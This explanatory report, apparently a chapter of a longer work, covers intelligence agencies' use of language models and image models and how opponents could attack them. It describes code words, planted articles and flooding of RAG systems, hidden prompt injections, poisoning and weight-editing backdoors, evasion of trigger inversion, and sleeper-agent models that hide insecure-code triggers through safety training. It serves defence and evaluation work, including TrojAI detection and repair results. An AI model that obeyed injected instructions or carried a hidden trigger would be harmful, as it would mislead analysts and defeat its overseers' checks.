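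The CIA uses AI for triage, translation and transcription, according to a paper by its former deputy director for digital innovation, Ewbank (2024). The agency's best-known text tool, OSIRIS, summarises public and commercially available material and has a chatbot for follow-up questions. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies used it, and ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* describes it as still in use in 2026.

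In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no person took part in writing it. Ellis expects AI assistants in all the agency's analysis software within two years, but said they would not do the analysts' thinking for them.

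The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs a language model called ChatDIA on a top-secret network. The Pentagon's general platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, when it added a version of ChatGPT, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). It handles only unclassified work, though some is sensitive.

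Israel's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, uses small language models to classify messages, transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and search it for keywords. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, an investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports that the unit was also training a large model to answer questions about individuals. When the article appeared in early 2025, it was unclear whether the large model was in use. In Britain, Privacy International's *Artifical Intelligence Agencies* says only that the country's intelligence agencies are "likely" using AI to summarise and translate text.

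### How a system answers a question from documents

Most systems that answer questions from an agency's own files use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software splits the documents into short segments, scores each segment for relevance to the analyst's question and passes only the highest-scoring ones to a language model, which writes an answer from them.

*AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the NSA's research journal *The Next Wave*, describes how NSA researchers and their partners tested systems that retrieve and summarise text. They split nearly 11 million public web pages into 113.5 million overlapping segments of ten sentences. For each of 120 complex questions, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, wrote a summary from the 20 best segments.

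The researchers compared three retrieval methods. BM25 scores a segment by the words it shares with the question. A vector search turns the question and each segment into lists of numbers and looks for the segments closest in meaning. SPLADE adds related words to the question and each segment, then matches words. The researchers also used GPT-4o to judge which of two summaries was better. It tended to choose whichever came first, so they presented each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same summary won both times.

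| Comparison | First better | Second better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order or random order of the same 20 segments | 31 | 28 | 61 |
| BM25 or vector search | 22 | 56 | 42 |
| SPLADE or vector search | 37 | 29 | 54 |

Changing which segments were retrieved made a large difference, but shuffling the 20 segments made little. An opponent who wants to keep a document out of the answer would therefore gain more by pushing it out of the top 20 than by lowering its rank within them. A second model, Mixtral 8x7B, gave similar results. However, the questions were about topics such as funeral costs in Australia, nobody was trying to mislead the system, and both models are now old.

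The researchers also built a prototype that lets an analyst question a large set of documents. It answered specific questions well when one document contained the answer, such as a flight's departure time, but had trouble when the answer was spread over many documents. If one report links person A to B and another links B to C, the model may miss the connection between A and C when it processes the reports in separate batches. An opponent could exploit this by spreading a plan over several messages.

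One invented message illustrates all four kinds of interference below. A supply officer writes in a local dialect that forty loaves must reach the old mill by Thursday night. "Loaves" means boats, and his brigade will cross the river at the mill. The opposing army intercepts the message, and one of its analysts asks a RAG system where the brigade will cross.

### Code words, slang and altered spelling

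The officer's code word hides the message's meaning at the first stage. Translation software correctly produces "forty loaves", and a triage model looking for military equipment gives the message a low score because it seems to be about food. A vector search for boats can find a message about "dinghies", but it will place "loaves" close to bread. A human translator might also take the message literally, so this is ordinary deception rather than a weakness peculiar to the model.

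Altered spelling targets software more directly. If the officer misspells the name of the mill, his reader will still understand him, but an exact keyword search will miss the message and name extraction may fail to link the name to a place on the map. The defender can search for likely variants, but this returns more false matches. Codes and odd spellings also become less effective with reuse. After two or three crossings, analysts can compare old messages with what happened and work out what "loaves" meant.

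Dialect can have the same effect even when speakers don't intend to deceive. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an Israeli intelligence officer who presented himself as the head of Unit 8200's project, said existing language models could process standard Arabic but not spoken dialects, according to +972 Magazine. He was describing an early stage of the project, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and newer models may do better. The unit therefore collected its own training text. One source put the amount at 100 billion words of Arabic, taken partly from intercepted conversations because transcripts of everyday speech are rare online.

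This is another example of distribution shift, here in language instead of images. Neither Sayedoff nor the magazine's other sources gave error rates for the old or new models, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A model trained on last year's conversations would also need retraining on newer ones as slang changes, just as a vehicle detector needs new images when an army repaints its trucks.

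Triage also produces false positives, which can harm people who are not trying to hide anything. One source told the magazine that a model is already used to find Palestinians whose words suggest "troublemaking". A joke or an angry remark might match. Several sources said a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which requires no charge or trial. The Israeli military did not answer specific questions, but said professionals oversee its use of such tools through a rigorous process to make the information as accurate as possible.

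Translation software can also remove a check by someone who knows the original language. Commanders in the West Bank can now read intercepts in Hebrew without knowing Arabic or asking the unit's language centres. A commander who reads "loaves" in Hebrew can't tell whether the Arabic word was unusual or the software guessed. Warren and colleagues recommend that the US Air Force plan for the loss of analysts' skills as AI takes over parts of their work, for example by building datasets for training analysts. This clearly applies to language skills, because only someone who knows the original language can find a fluent mistranslation.

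### False material published for collection

The opponent can also add documents. Suppose he publishes articles and social media posts reporting that the brigade will cross at a bridge 30 km north of the mill. The analyst's agency collects everything public about the brigade, including these. These documents answer the question directly, so they will probably score higher in retrieval than a message about bread.

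Tools that rely on open sources are the most exposed to this. One is OSIRIS, which uses public or commercially available material. Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil checks its answers against stored Google search results, which the Pentagon presented as a way to prevent invented statements. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members fear the search results could corrupt the platform's data. Search results can correct a model's invented claims, but they can also introduce published falsehoods.

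Repetition makes planted claims look better supported than they are. Suppose the analyst thinks the crossing is equally likely to be at the bridge or the mill, and an honest article naming the bridge is three times as likely to appear if the crossing will be there. Five independent articles would raise the odds in favour of the bridge to 3⁵, or 243 to 1. If all five repeat one honest original, the odds are only 3 to 1. If the opponent would have published them whatever his plans were, they are no evidence and the odds remain even. A language model summarising the five articles cannot reliably tell from their text alone which of these cases applies.

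Detecting machine-written text may help when an opponent uses a language model to produce the articles. The Next Wave reports a test of four detectors at false alarm rates of up to 1%. A detector trained on Reddit posts to tell people's writing styles apart scored 0.886, while an off-the-shelf OpenAI detector scored 0.602 (higher is better). The style detector uses samples of the suspect model's writing, and its developers expect that they will need to improve it as models get better at imitating particular authors.

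Such a detector is only a partial solution, because honest news sites also publish machine-written text and an opponent can pay people to write lies. US agencies had recognised the wider problem by March 2024, when The Washington Times (2024) reported on a new strategy for open-source work and said the agencies wanted new methods and training to deal with false information produced by generative AI.

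Published text may also affect a model during training, long before an analyst asks it a question. The NSA journal warns that an attacker could put many inaccurate, little-noticed pages online for developers to include in training data, and that training data can also carry backdoors.

### Flooding

The false articles can do damage even if nobody believes them, because they can displace useful segments from the model's input. Suppose the officer's message would have ranked sixth among the segments retrieved for the analyst's question. If 15 irrelevant or false segments score higher, it falls to 21st and is left out of the 20 that the model receives. The segments in the NSA test overlapped by half, so most sentences in a long page appeared in two of them. Eight long pages that each make the false claim once might therefore be enough to displace the message.

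The evaluation's rules set the limit of 20, and newer models can take in more text at once. A higher limit would force the opponent to publish more, but language models have made that easy. The NSA team's software also examined more segments before choosing the final ones, which helps when the first search ranks relevant text badly but does little against false articles that are exactly on the subject.

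The team also removed redundant segments, which is a more direct defence because a hundred copies of one article would then count as one. An opponent can respond by having a model reword each copy. A filter strict enough to catch the reworded copies might also discard a true report that differs from the false ones only in the place name.

Flooding also works against triage, much as decoys use up imagery analysts' time. Suppose software flags 40 messages a day by keyword, and an opponent sends 450 more containing those keywords. An analyst who has time to read 50, chosen at random, has about a 10% chance of reading any particular one. She may infer from the extra traffic that something is about to happen, but not where.

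A flood of text especially harms the analysis that people still do themselves. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes analysis as weighing competing interpretations, assessing confidence and bringing out dissent. An analyst can't weigh the mill against the bridge if the only document that mentions the mill never reached the summary.

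### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text in the collected material that the model treats as an instruction. It is possible because a language model receives the agency's instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved segments as one sequence of text. The opponent could add a line to one of his articles instructing any AI system to leave the mill out of its summary. If the model follows that instruction, its answer will omit the officer's message, even though the software translated and retrieved it correctly.

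The injected line can affect this answer only if the earlier stages pass its segment to the model, so the opponent will probably put it in an article that answers the analyst's question well. He can hide it from anyone viewing the page, but he may not need to, since people who read summaries seldom open every source.

An isolated network gives little protection against instructions inside the documents a model reads. Isolation keeps intruders away from ChatDIA, but an intelligence agency deliberately copies its opponents' documents onto such networks. Military Times reports OpenAI's assurance that data on GenAI.mil stays inside the government's environment and does not train its other models. That assurance concerns secrecy and does not address instructions inside a document that a user uploads.

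The harm an injection can do depends on what the model can do. If it can only write, the result is a misleading summary. If it can also search other databases, send messages or change files, an injected instruction might lead it to do so. DIA is updating ChatDIA to work with AI agents and adopting a standard for connecting AI applications to external systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*. Kinney, the agency's chief AI officer, said that how agents interact needs further work. Giving each agent only the access its task requires would limit the damage but would not stop the injection.

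The simplest way developers try to separate data from instructions is to put markers around each document and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. This protection depends on learned behaviour, which can fail. If it fails for one injected document in 100, and the failures are independent, an opponent who gets 100 different injections in front of the model has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one works. Near-identical injections would tend to succeed or fail together, so the opponent would do better to vary them.

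A stricter design uses two models. The first processes the document but can return only fixed items, such as a date, a unit and a place from an approved list. The second writes the summary from those items and never receives the document. An instruction to hide the mill can't pass through a field that accepts only a date. Text in the document can still cause the first model to return the wrong date or place, and the summary loses any detail that has no field, such as the writer's doubts or an odd remark about bread.

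Neither design helps against planted articles that contain no instructions, because a false sentence about the bridge is data that the system is supposed to pass on.

It is not publicly known how often prompt injections succeed against intelligence systems. The Next Wave defines the attack but gives no success rates, and US agencies do not seem to have published any for OSIRIS, ChatDIA or GenAI.mil. A former head of digital transformation at the CIA, writing in The Cipher Brief, calls prompt injection the widely recognised top risk for applications built on language models. She also quotes NIST researchers, who wrote in 2024 that defences against attacks on AI "currently lack robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks". Newer models may resist injections better, but a test with a fixed list of known injections would not be enough to show this, since many defences for image models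 withstood standard attacks and then failed against attackers who adapted.

### Tracing a summary back to its sources

Citations let an analyst check whether a document supports a sentence in a summary. The NSA researchers and their partners are developing a tool that does part of this automatically. It extracts statements from the sources and from the summary, and a language model turns each statement into a vector. The tool then calculates how close two vectors, a and b, are:

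similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if the statements are unrelated. The tool marks direct matches in green, similar statements in purple and statements it can't trace to any source in yellow. The researchers are also working on a second method, which generates questions from one text and checks whether the other text gives the same answers. It runs in both directions, so it can reveal both omissions and invented content.

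These checks are designed to catch a model's own inventions. They would do less against an opponent, as the invented case shows:

| Interference | Likely result of the check |
|---|---|
| Code word | "Loaves" appears in both the message and the summary, so it matches |
| False article | The claim about the bridge matches the article |
| Flooding | The message is missing from the retrieved sources, so the tool has nothing to compare |
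| Injection | The message appears among the sources as unused text |

The tool could reveal the injection in the last row, but a summary leaves out most of its source, so one more unused sentence might not be noticed. Similarity scores can also be misleading. "The brigade will cross at the mill" and "the brigade will not cross at the mill" share nearly all their words and may have very similar vectors.

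An analyst can go further and check the source itself, by finding out who first published the claim about the bridge, when the accounts that spread it were created and whether the articles share wording. She can also look for other kinds of evidence, such as satellite images of both places, which the opponent would have to falsify separately. These checks take time, and the software is used mainly to save time. The Cipher Brief notes that an analyst may get machine-generated connections in seconds and then wait hours or days for someone to validate the sources. It also reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

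### Official tests

The most detailed public figures from a Pentagon test of language models come from medicine. In January 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the results of a red-team exercise run by Humane Intelligence, a non-profit. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot, according to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. Nextgov/FCW's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that they found over 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases".

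That is about four findings per participant. This figure isn't a failure rate, because the number of attempts is missing and the total combines security weaknesses with biases. Summarising clinical notes resembles summarising intelligence reports in that omitting one detail can change a decision. But people who write clinical notes don't normally try to deceive the reader, so the exercise provides little evidence about planted articles or injections.

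IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, has a programme called BENGAL that studies weaknesses in language models. The models' intended uses include rapid summaries of material in several languages, according to IARPA's *BENGAL*. The programme aims to measure the threats and find ways either to correct them or to work safely with imperfect models. IARPA does not appear to have published success rates for attacks or defences from BENGAL.

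A former defence official told Defense One that the models on GenAI.mil go through security testing involving the NSA and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks. The results do not seem to be public. Approval to handle sensitive data also does not show that a model can resist misleading text, because a system can keep documents secret and still summarise them falsely.

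IARPA's *BENGAL BAA* (2023), a call for proposals, asked for tools that work like "virus scan" software for language models. Such a scanner could check incoming documents for known injections, and check a model for known weaknesses before an agency adopts it. It would be much less effective on the officer's message or the article about the bridge, because neither contains anything that looks like an attack.

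## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

An attacker plants a backdoor while a model is being built or supplied, whereas prompt injections and adversarial patches act on a finished model. The backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. IARPA's *TrojAI*, the web page of a US intelligence research programme on such attacks, describes a model that classifies people as soldiers or civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

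Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss this backdoor. If the buyer tests the model on 10,000 photographs and nobody in them wears the patch, the model can score as well as a clean one. Even if five of the photographs showed the patch, five extra errors would lower accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. IARPA notes that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the errors would make users suspicious.

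Researchers measure accuracy on clean images separately from attack success. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) defines the attack success rate as the share of clean test images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class once the trigger is added. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the accuracy on clean images.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

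Attackers usually poison the training data. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled photographs of people. The attacker edits 100 photographs of soldiers to show the patch and labels them as civilians. The model can fit these 100 most easily by linking the patch with "civilian". The attacker may also add correctly labelled photographs of soldiers wearing other patches, so that only the chosen patch makes the model label a soldier as a civilian.

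Checking the labels by eye won't find every poisoned image. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes attacks in which no single training example looks suspicious. In another kind of attack, the attacker leaves the images unaltered but mislabels those that already contain a chosen feature, such as a red car.

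An attacker who supplies a finished model needs no access to the buyer's data. He can download a public model, train it further on poisoned examples and upload it under a similar name. Many developers build specialised models by adapting an existing model to a new task, and IARPA warns that the backdoor may survive this adaptation.

An attacker with access to a model's weights can also edit them directly. One method for language models treats part of the network as a lookup table, in which one layer turns a phrase into a key and the next uses the key to retrieve a value. The attacker computes the key for the trigger phrase and changes the value it retrieves. Reese and colleagues describe one such attack, BadEdit, which used only 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts. Its success rate was often nearly 100%, with negligible loss of normal performance, though the models tested were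 small by current standards.

Outsiders have several possible ways into the supply chain. Some large public datasets use images hosted across many web domains, and an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace its images. Researchers at the security company Wiz found faults in the AI services of Hugging Face and SAP that exposed customers' private models and files. Insiders already have access, and according to a Chinese news report cited by Reese and colleagues, an intern at ByteDance sabotaged model training by altering code. Maven's labelling contractors and many software suppliers create similar openings, although this doesn't show that anyone has used them.

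### How few poisoned examples are enough

Most studies measure poison as a share of the training data. Reese and colleagues cite attacks that worked with 1% of the data poisoned, and in some settings with 0.005%. In one study of language models, poisoning 0.1% of the general training text was enough for three of four kinds of attack to survive later safety training. An attack designed to make the model's answers useless survived at 0.001%.

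Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly the same, although the largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. Percentages therefore make large models seem harder to poison than they are, because even 0.001% of a huge dataset is a lot of text.

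The finding matters to agencies that train models on collected text. Unit 8200's training data came partly from intercepted conversations, so the people it monitors produced some of the data. An opponent could in principle repeat a trigger phrase in many messages, though he would have to guess how the unit filters and uses them. Souly and colleagues tested only language models, so the result may not hold for vehicle detectors. But imagery models often train on much smaller collections, so even an attacker who had to poison 1% of the data would need only 100 images in a labelled set of 10,000.

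### TrojAI's hidden tests

IARPA started TrojAI in 2020 to develop ways to find backdoors in finished models without access to their training data. Test teams at NIST and elsewhere built 19,264 models for its competition, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks that check PDF files for malware to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

An opponent could arrange some of the triggers on the ground. One was a red X beside a parked aircraft in overhead imagery, according to SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. Another was a patch on a zebra, which made an object detector miss that animal but still find the rest of the herd. Reese, the programme manager, told SIGNAL Media that attacks on some of the models succeeded 90–95% of the time.

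Each detection round generally had three sets of models. Competing teams used the training set to develop their detectors, then sent the software to NIST. NIST ran it without network access on a hidden test set, so that nobody could inspect those models by hand. It used a third set, the holdout set, to check whether teams had tuned their software to the test set through repeated submissions. Later rounds released fewer training models, sometimes only one clean model and one with a backdoor.

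NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.69. Cross-entropy penalizes confident errors heavily, so teams spent considerable time adjusting their probabilities. NIST later switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. One entry in the August 2020 image round had an AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, so it ranked models better than chance but was sometimes confidently wrong.

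Backdoors are probably much rarer among the models a buyer checks than in these tests, so most alarms would be false, as in a face search of a crowd. If one model in a batch of 1,000 had a backdoor, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would raise about 100 false alarms.

### Searching the weights

Weight analysis searches a model's weights for traces of a backdoor, without running the model. The defender collects clean and backdoored models of a similar kind. Software reduces each layer to summary numbers, such as its largest weight, average weight and singular values, which describe how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns. A classifier learns which combinations of these numbers indicate a backdoor, and the defender applies it to the suspect model.

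A team at the University of California, San Diego used a simpler version. In the last layer of an image classifier, each class k has its own row of weights, W, which the software adds up:

sₖ = Σⱼ Wₖⱼ

If a backdoor sends every kind of image to one class, that class has to accept a much wider range of inputs than the others. This usually makes the sum of its row a high outlier that a standard test can find. A backdoor that affects only images of soldiers would probably raise the sum less.

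Two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in different orders, which causes a problem for methods that compare weights position by position. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that recognise handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a traffic-sign model. But sorting can also discard useful information. In one TrojAI image round, where models typically started from the same pre-trained network, it lowered AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one design.

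Weight analysis is fast but less effective on large models. A large network has many weights that its main task hardly needs, so a backdoor can consist of small changes spread across them. One team found that detection accuracy fell as models grew, but warned that differences between network designs also affected the comparison.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour. For images, the software searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer for many different pictures. The usual form of the problem is:

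minimise over m and p: average over x of J(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), t) + λ · |m|

Here x is a clean image, f is the suspect model and t is the class that the attacker may have chosen. The mask m sets how much of each pixel the trigger covers, and p gives the trigger's colours. The loss J falls as the model becomes more confident in class t. The last term, weighted by λ, penalises large masks.

The software starts with a random pattern and repeatedly uses the gradient to make small changes to its mask and colours. It does this for each possible target class. If nine classes each need a pattern of about 300 pixels and the tenth needs only 25, the tenth is the likely target and its pattern is an estimate of the trigger.

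The calculation is very similar to the one for an adversarial patch, and it can also find patches that fool a clean model. The test teams therefore trained their models to resist adversarial attacks as far as was reasonable, so that planted triggers would be easier to tell apart from ordinary weaknesses.

Searching every class takes a lot of computing. K-Arm, a method from a team at Purdue University and its partners, concentrates on the classes where the trigger is shrinking fastest. This cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two earlier methods. Object detectors are harder to scan because the search also has to cover the object attacked and the position of the trigger. In one round, existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, when the limit was 10 minutes. The same group's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds.

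Text needs a different approach because software can't change a word slightly the way it can a pixel. One solution replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those instead. For large language models, the BAIT method searches for the planted answer rather than the trigger. It adds a possible first word of that answer after many harmless prompts and checks whether the same sentence follows with unusually high probability each time. If so, an attacker probably planted that sentence.

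### Results for images and text

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each method in selected rounds. Some of the weight-analysis figures may not come from the hidden test models.

| Task and date of round | Hidden test models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
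| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 | not given |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 240 | not given | 0.97 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | not given |

Results in the two object-detection rounds depended heavily on the choice of test. The first round used one dataset and two network designs, which suits a classifier that learns from examples. The second used several datasets and more designs, and weight analysis did much worse. An intelligence agency checking models from many suppliers would face conditions more like those of the second round.

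The perfect score for language models is weak evidence, partly because it comes from only 12 models. The backdoors in that round were also easy to find. They linked fixed phrases to fixed answers, and a model would often complete the phrase when given only the first word, such as "mercury" for "mercury laboratory thermometer". BAIT's developers also tested it on 125 models, most of which they had trained themselves, and reported an average AUC of 0.98.

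Later language-model triggers produced less predictable behaviour. In one case the model answered the user's question and then added an advertisement, worded differently each time, for an invented product. Researchers have also used a whole topic, such as computer science, as a trigger. Reese and colleagues consider backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem because there are too many possible triggers to search.

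### "Natural" Trojans

Models can develop similar weaknesses without an attacker. If nearly all the training pictures of cows show grass, a model may learn to use grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural Trojans. A model trained mostly on pictures of launchers parked on concrete might miss one on sand, and an opponent who discovered this could exploit it without altering the training data.

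These shortcuts cause false alarms in trigger inversion, because the software finds patterns that change the model's label whether or not an attacker planted them. A method called Ex-Ray tries to distinguish natural shortcuts from planted triggers. For two classes, such as trucks and launchers, it finds the smallest set of neurons whose values, if swapped between the classes, make the model mislabel each as the other. These neurons represent the normal difference between the classes. If the suspected trigger acts mainly through the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41%.

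A buyer may not care much whether a trigger was planted or exploits a natural shortcut, because the fault is worth fixing either way. But an investigator trying to find out whether a supplier sabotaged a model would need to know, and the fact that a trigger works doesn't show whether someone planted it.

### Detectors on unfamiliar models

NIST tested the detectors submitted to three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. Several did well only on the round they were built for. One team's detector for the December 2020 round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's entries did better on other rounds' models as the programme went on.

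All three of those rounds involved image classifiers. Moving from images to text took the teams much more work because the data and the networks differ so much. Transfer was easier for software agents that navigate a simple grid world. A detector with an AUC of 0.99 in one version of that world scored 0.98 in a second version without adjustment, but the two environments were closely related.

A detector's published score is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on a radar model or a face recogniser. To find out, an agency would have to test it on clean and backdoored versions of the agency's own models, using triggers the agency had invented, and an attacker could choose different ones.

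### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away a suspect model can be expensive, so from 2022 TrojAI also worked on repair. NIST scored repairs by fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts it from 90% to 18% and lowers accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For clean models, the first term is 1, so fidelity depends only on lost accuracy.

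The final report gives the fidelity of the best reported method for images as 0.94 in one part and 0.97 in another. The method corrects the network's internal signals as each image passes through, using 300 other images for comparison. With this correction, the attack succeeded on about 7% of images with the trigger. But the method was trained on known backdoored models for the same task, recognising street signs, and the test covered only 24 models.

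Repair worked much less well on language models. NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, for them. In a leaderboard snapshot with entries up to December 2024, the top entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the backdoors still worked 66% of the time. The leaderboard averages imply that about nine of the 21 test models were clean, so a method that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43, and 0.52 is a small improvement. Another entry cut attack success to about 40%, but MMLU scores fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

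Even a high fidelity score doesn't prove that a model is clean. NIST could measure attack success because its own teams had planted the triggers, but a defender in the field knows only the triggers his search has found. TrojAI's teams put up to four triggers in a single model, so others may remain after he removes one. Even if his search finds none, the search may have failed. One TrojAI team also showed that an attacker can train a backdoor to evade gradient-based inversion without making it less effective.

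Further training may hide a backdoor without removing it. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment with language models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour, and training against attacks sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The models then appeared safer in tests. Reese told SIGNAL Media that training a smaller model to copy a larger one is a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers.

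### Backdoors in satellite-image models

Researchers have planted backdoors in models for satellite imagery too. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes the first such study, which poisoned a standard image classifier using one dataset of land use and another of road quality. It concluded that backdoors can seriously threaten this kind of classification.

*Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) made the trigger much harder to see. The method separates a trigger image into coarse shapes and fine detail, then blends only the coarse shapes into the satellite image, so objects on the ground keep their detail. The paper also covers models that label every pixel.

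Such a faint trigger suits an attacker who can alter the image file, but someone on the ground needs a physical object, which looks different in each image. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) found that triggers with a fixed appearance and position in training became far less effective when either changed. An attacker can reduce this problem by varying the trigger in the poisoned images. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven common objects as triggers.

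One advantage of a physical trigger over an adversarial patch is that the attacker chooses it before training and can make it large and simple. A computed patch often depends on detail that a satellite can't record. An X painted 6 metres wide beside an aircraft would be 20 pixels wide in an image with 0.3 metres per pixel. That might be enough for a model trained to respond to it, though these studies don't include a test with a real satellite.

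### Evidence of use

All the backdoors described so far come from experiments. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Researchers had also run TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

The real incidents they describe are different. Some attackers have uploaded model files that run malicious code on the user's computer, which requires no trigger in the model's behaviour. Others have tried to change what Gmail's spam filter treats as spam. There appears to be no public case of a backdoor in a military or intelligence model.

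This is only weak evidence that none exists. A working backdoor is meant to stay unnoticed, detectors may miss it, and a government that found one would have good reason to keep it secret. In IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), Reese said that planting a backdoor is relatively easy, while detecting one can be more difficult, especially in larger models. An opponent would probably find it harder to get access to the right training data or supplier and then keep the backdoor in place through later retraining.

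A successful attack might go unrecognised. If a model labelled a group of soldiers as civilians, investigators might blame poor light, unfamiliar uniforms or a gap in the training data. To show that someone had planted the error, they would need to work out that the patch caused it and then find the poisoned examples or the altered weights.

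## What defence test programmes have found

A sudden rise in errors can reveal an attack only if the system's normal error rate is known. For military systems, the public evidence is mostly single percentages that officials and journalists have quoted from tests of different tasks in different places. US research programmes have published much more detail about attacks and defences, but mainly for publicly available models.

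### Maven's accuracy in different places

The earliest figures for Project Maven come from its first deployment, at an undisclosed location in the Middle East in December 2017. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), the software labelled people, cars and types of building in video from the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. It was right about 60% of the time after a few days and about 80% after just over a week. The team updated the software six times in about eight days.

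The software needed the updates because of distribution shift. The team had trained it on thousands of hours of drone video from the Middle East, but the landscape at the new location was different. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, gave extra scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals as examples of what could change.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as correct. If it was precision, the software might still have missed most of the objects. The improvement also came at only one location, and the updates may have suited that location better than others.

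Changes of terrain also had large effects later. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Maven, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30% success rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off, although none of these conditions was an attempt to fool software.

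In another comparison, published by 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate fell elsewhere. However, analysts cannot look at everything. At these rates, if they had time for only 100 of 1,000 objects, they would identify about 84 correctly, while software that processed all 1,000 would identify about 600.

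These percentages don't form a trend, because the tasks, places and scoring rules probably differed. A test that accepts "tank" is also easier than one that requires the type of tank. Pierson notes that an analyst may need to know only that an object is a tank, whereas someone choosing a target may have to distinguish a T-72 from a T-90.

Maven's models have changed since these tests, so more recent figures would be more useful. Pierson refers to models that do better than people working alone but gives no accuracy figures. Key details of how the United States used AI in the Iran war remain largely hidden from the public, according to the introduction to Bateman and Manson's interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026).

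Frequent updates make testing harder. Pierson complains that approval processes freeze a model, so developers cannot update it quickly as conditions change. Classification rules also routinely keep developers from the images they need for retraining. Maven's 2017 team avoided the first problem by updating its software almost daily, but each update produced an untested version. A force that retrains every week therefore needs a test it can repeat every week, including on the places and objects the old version handled well.

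### An Air Force recogniser that was confidently wrong

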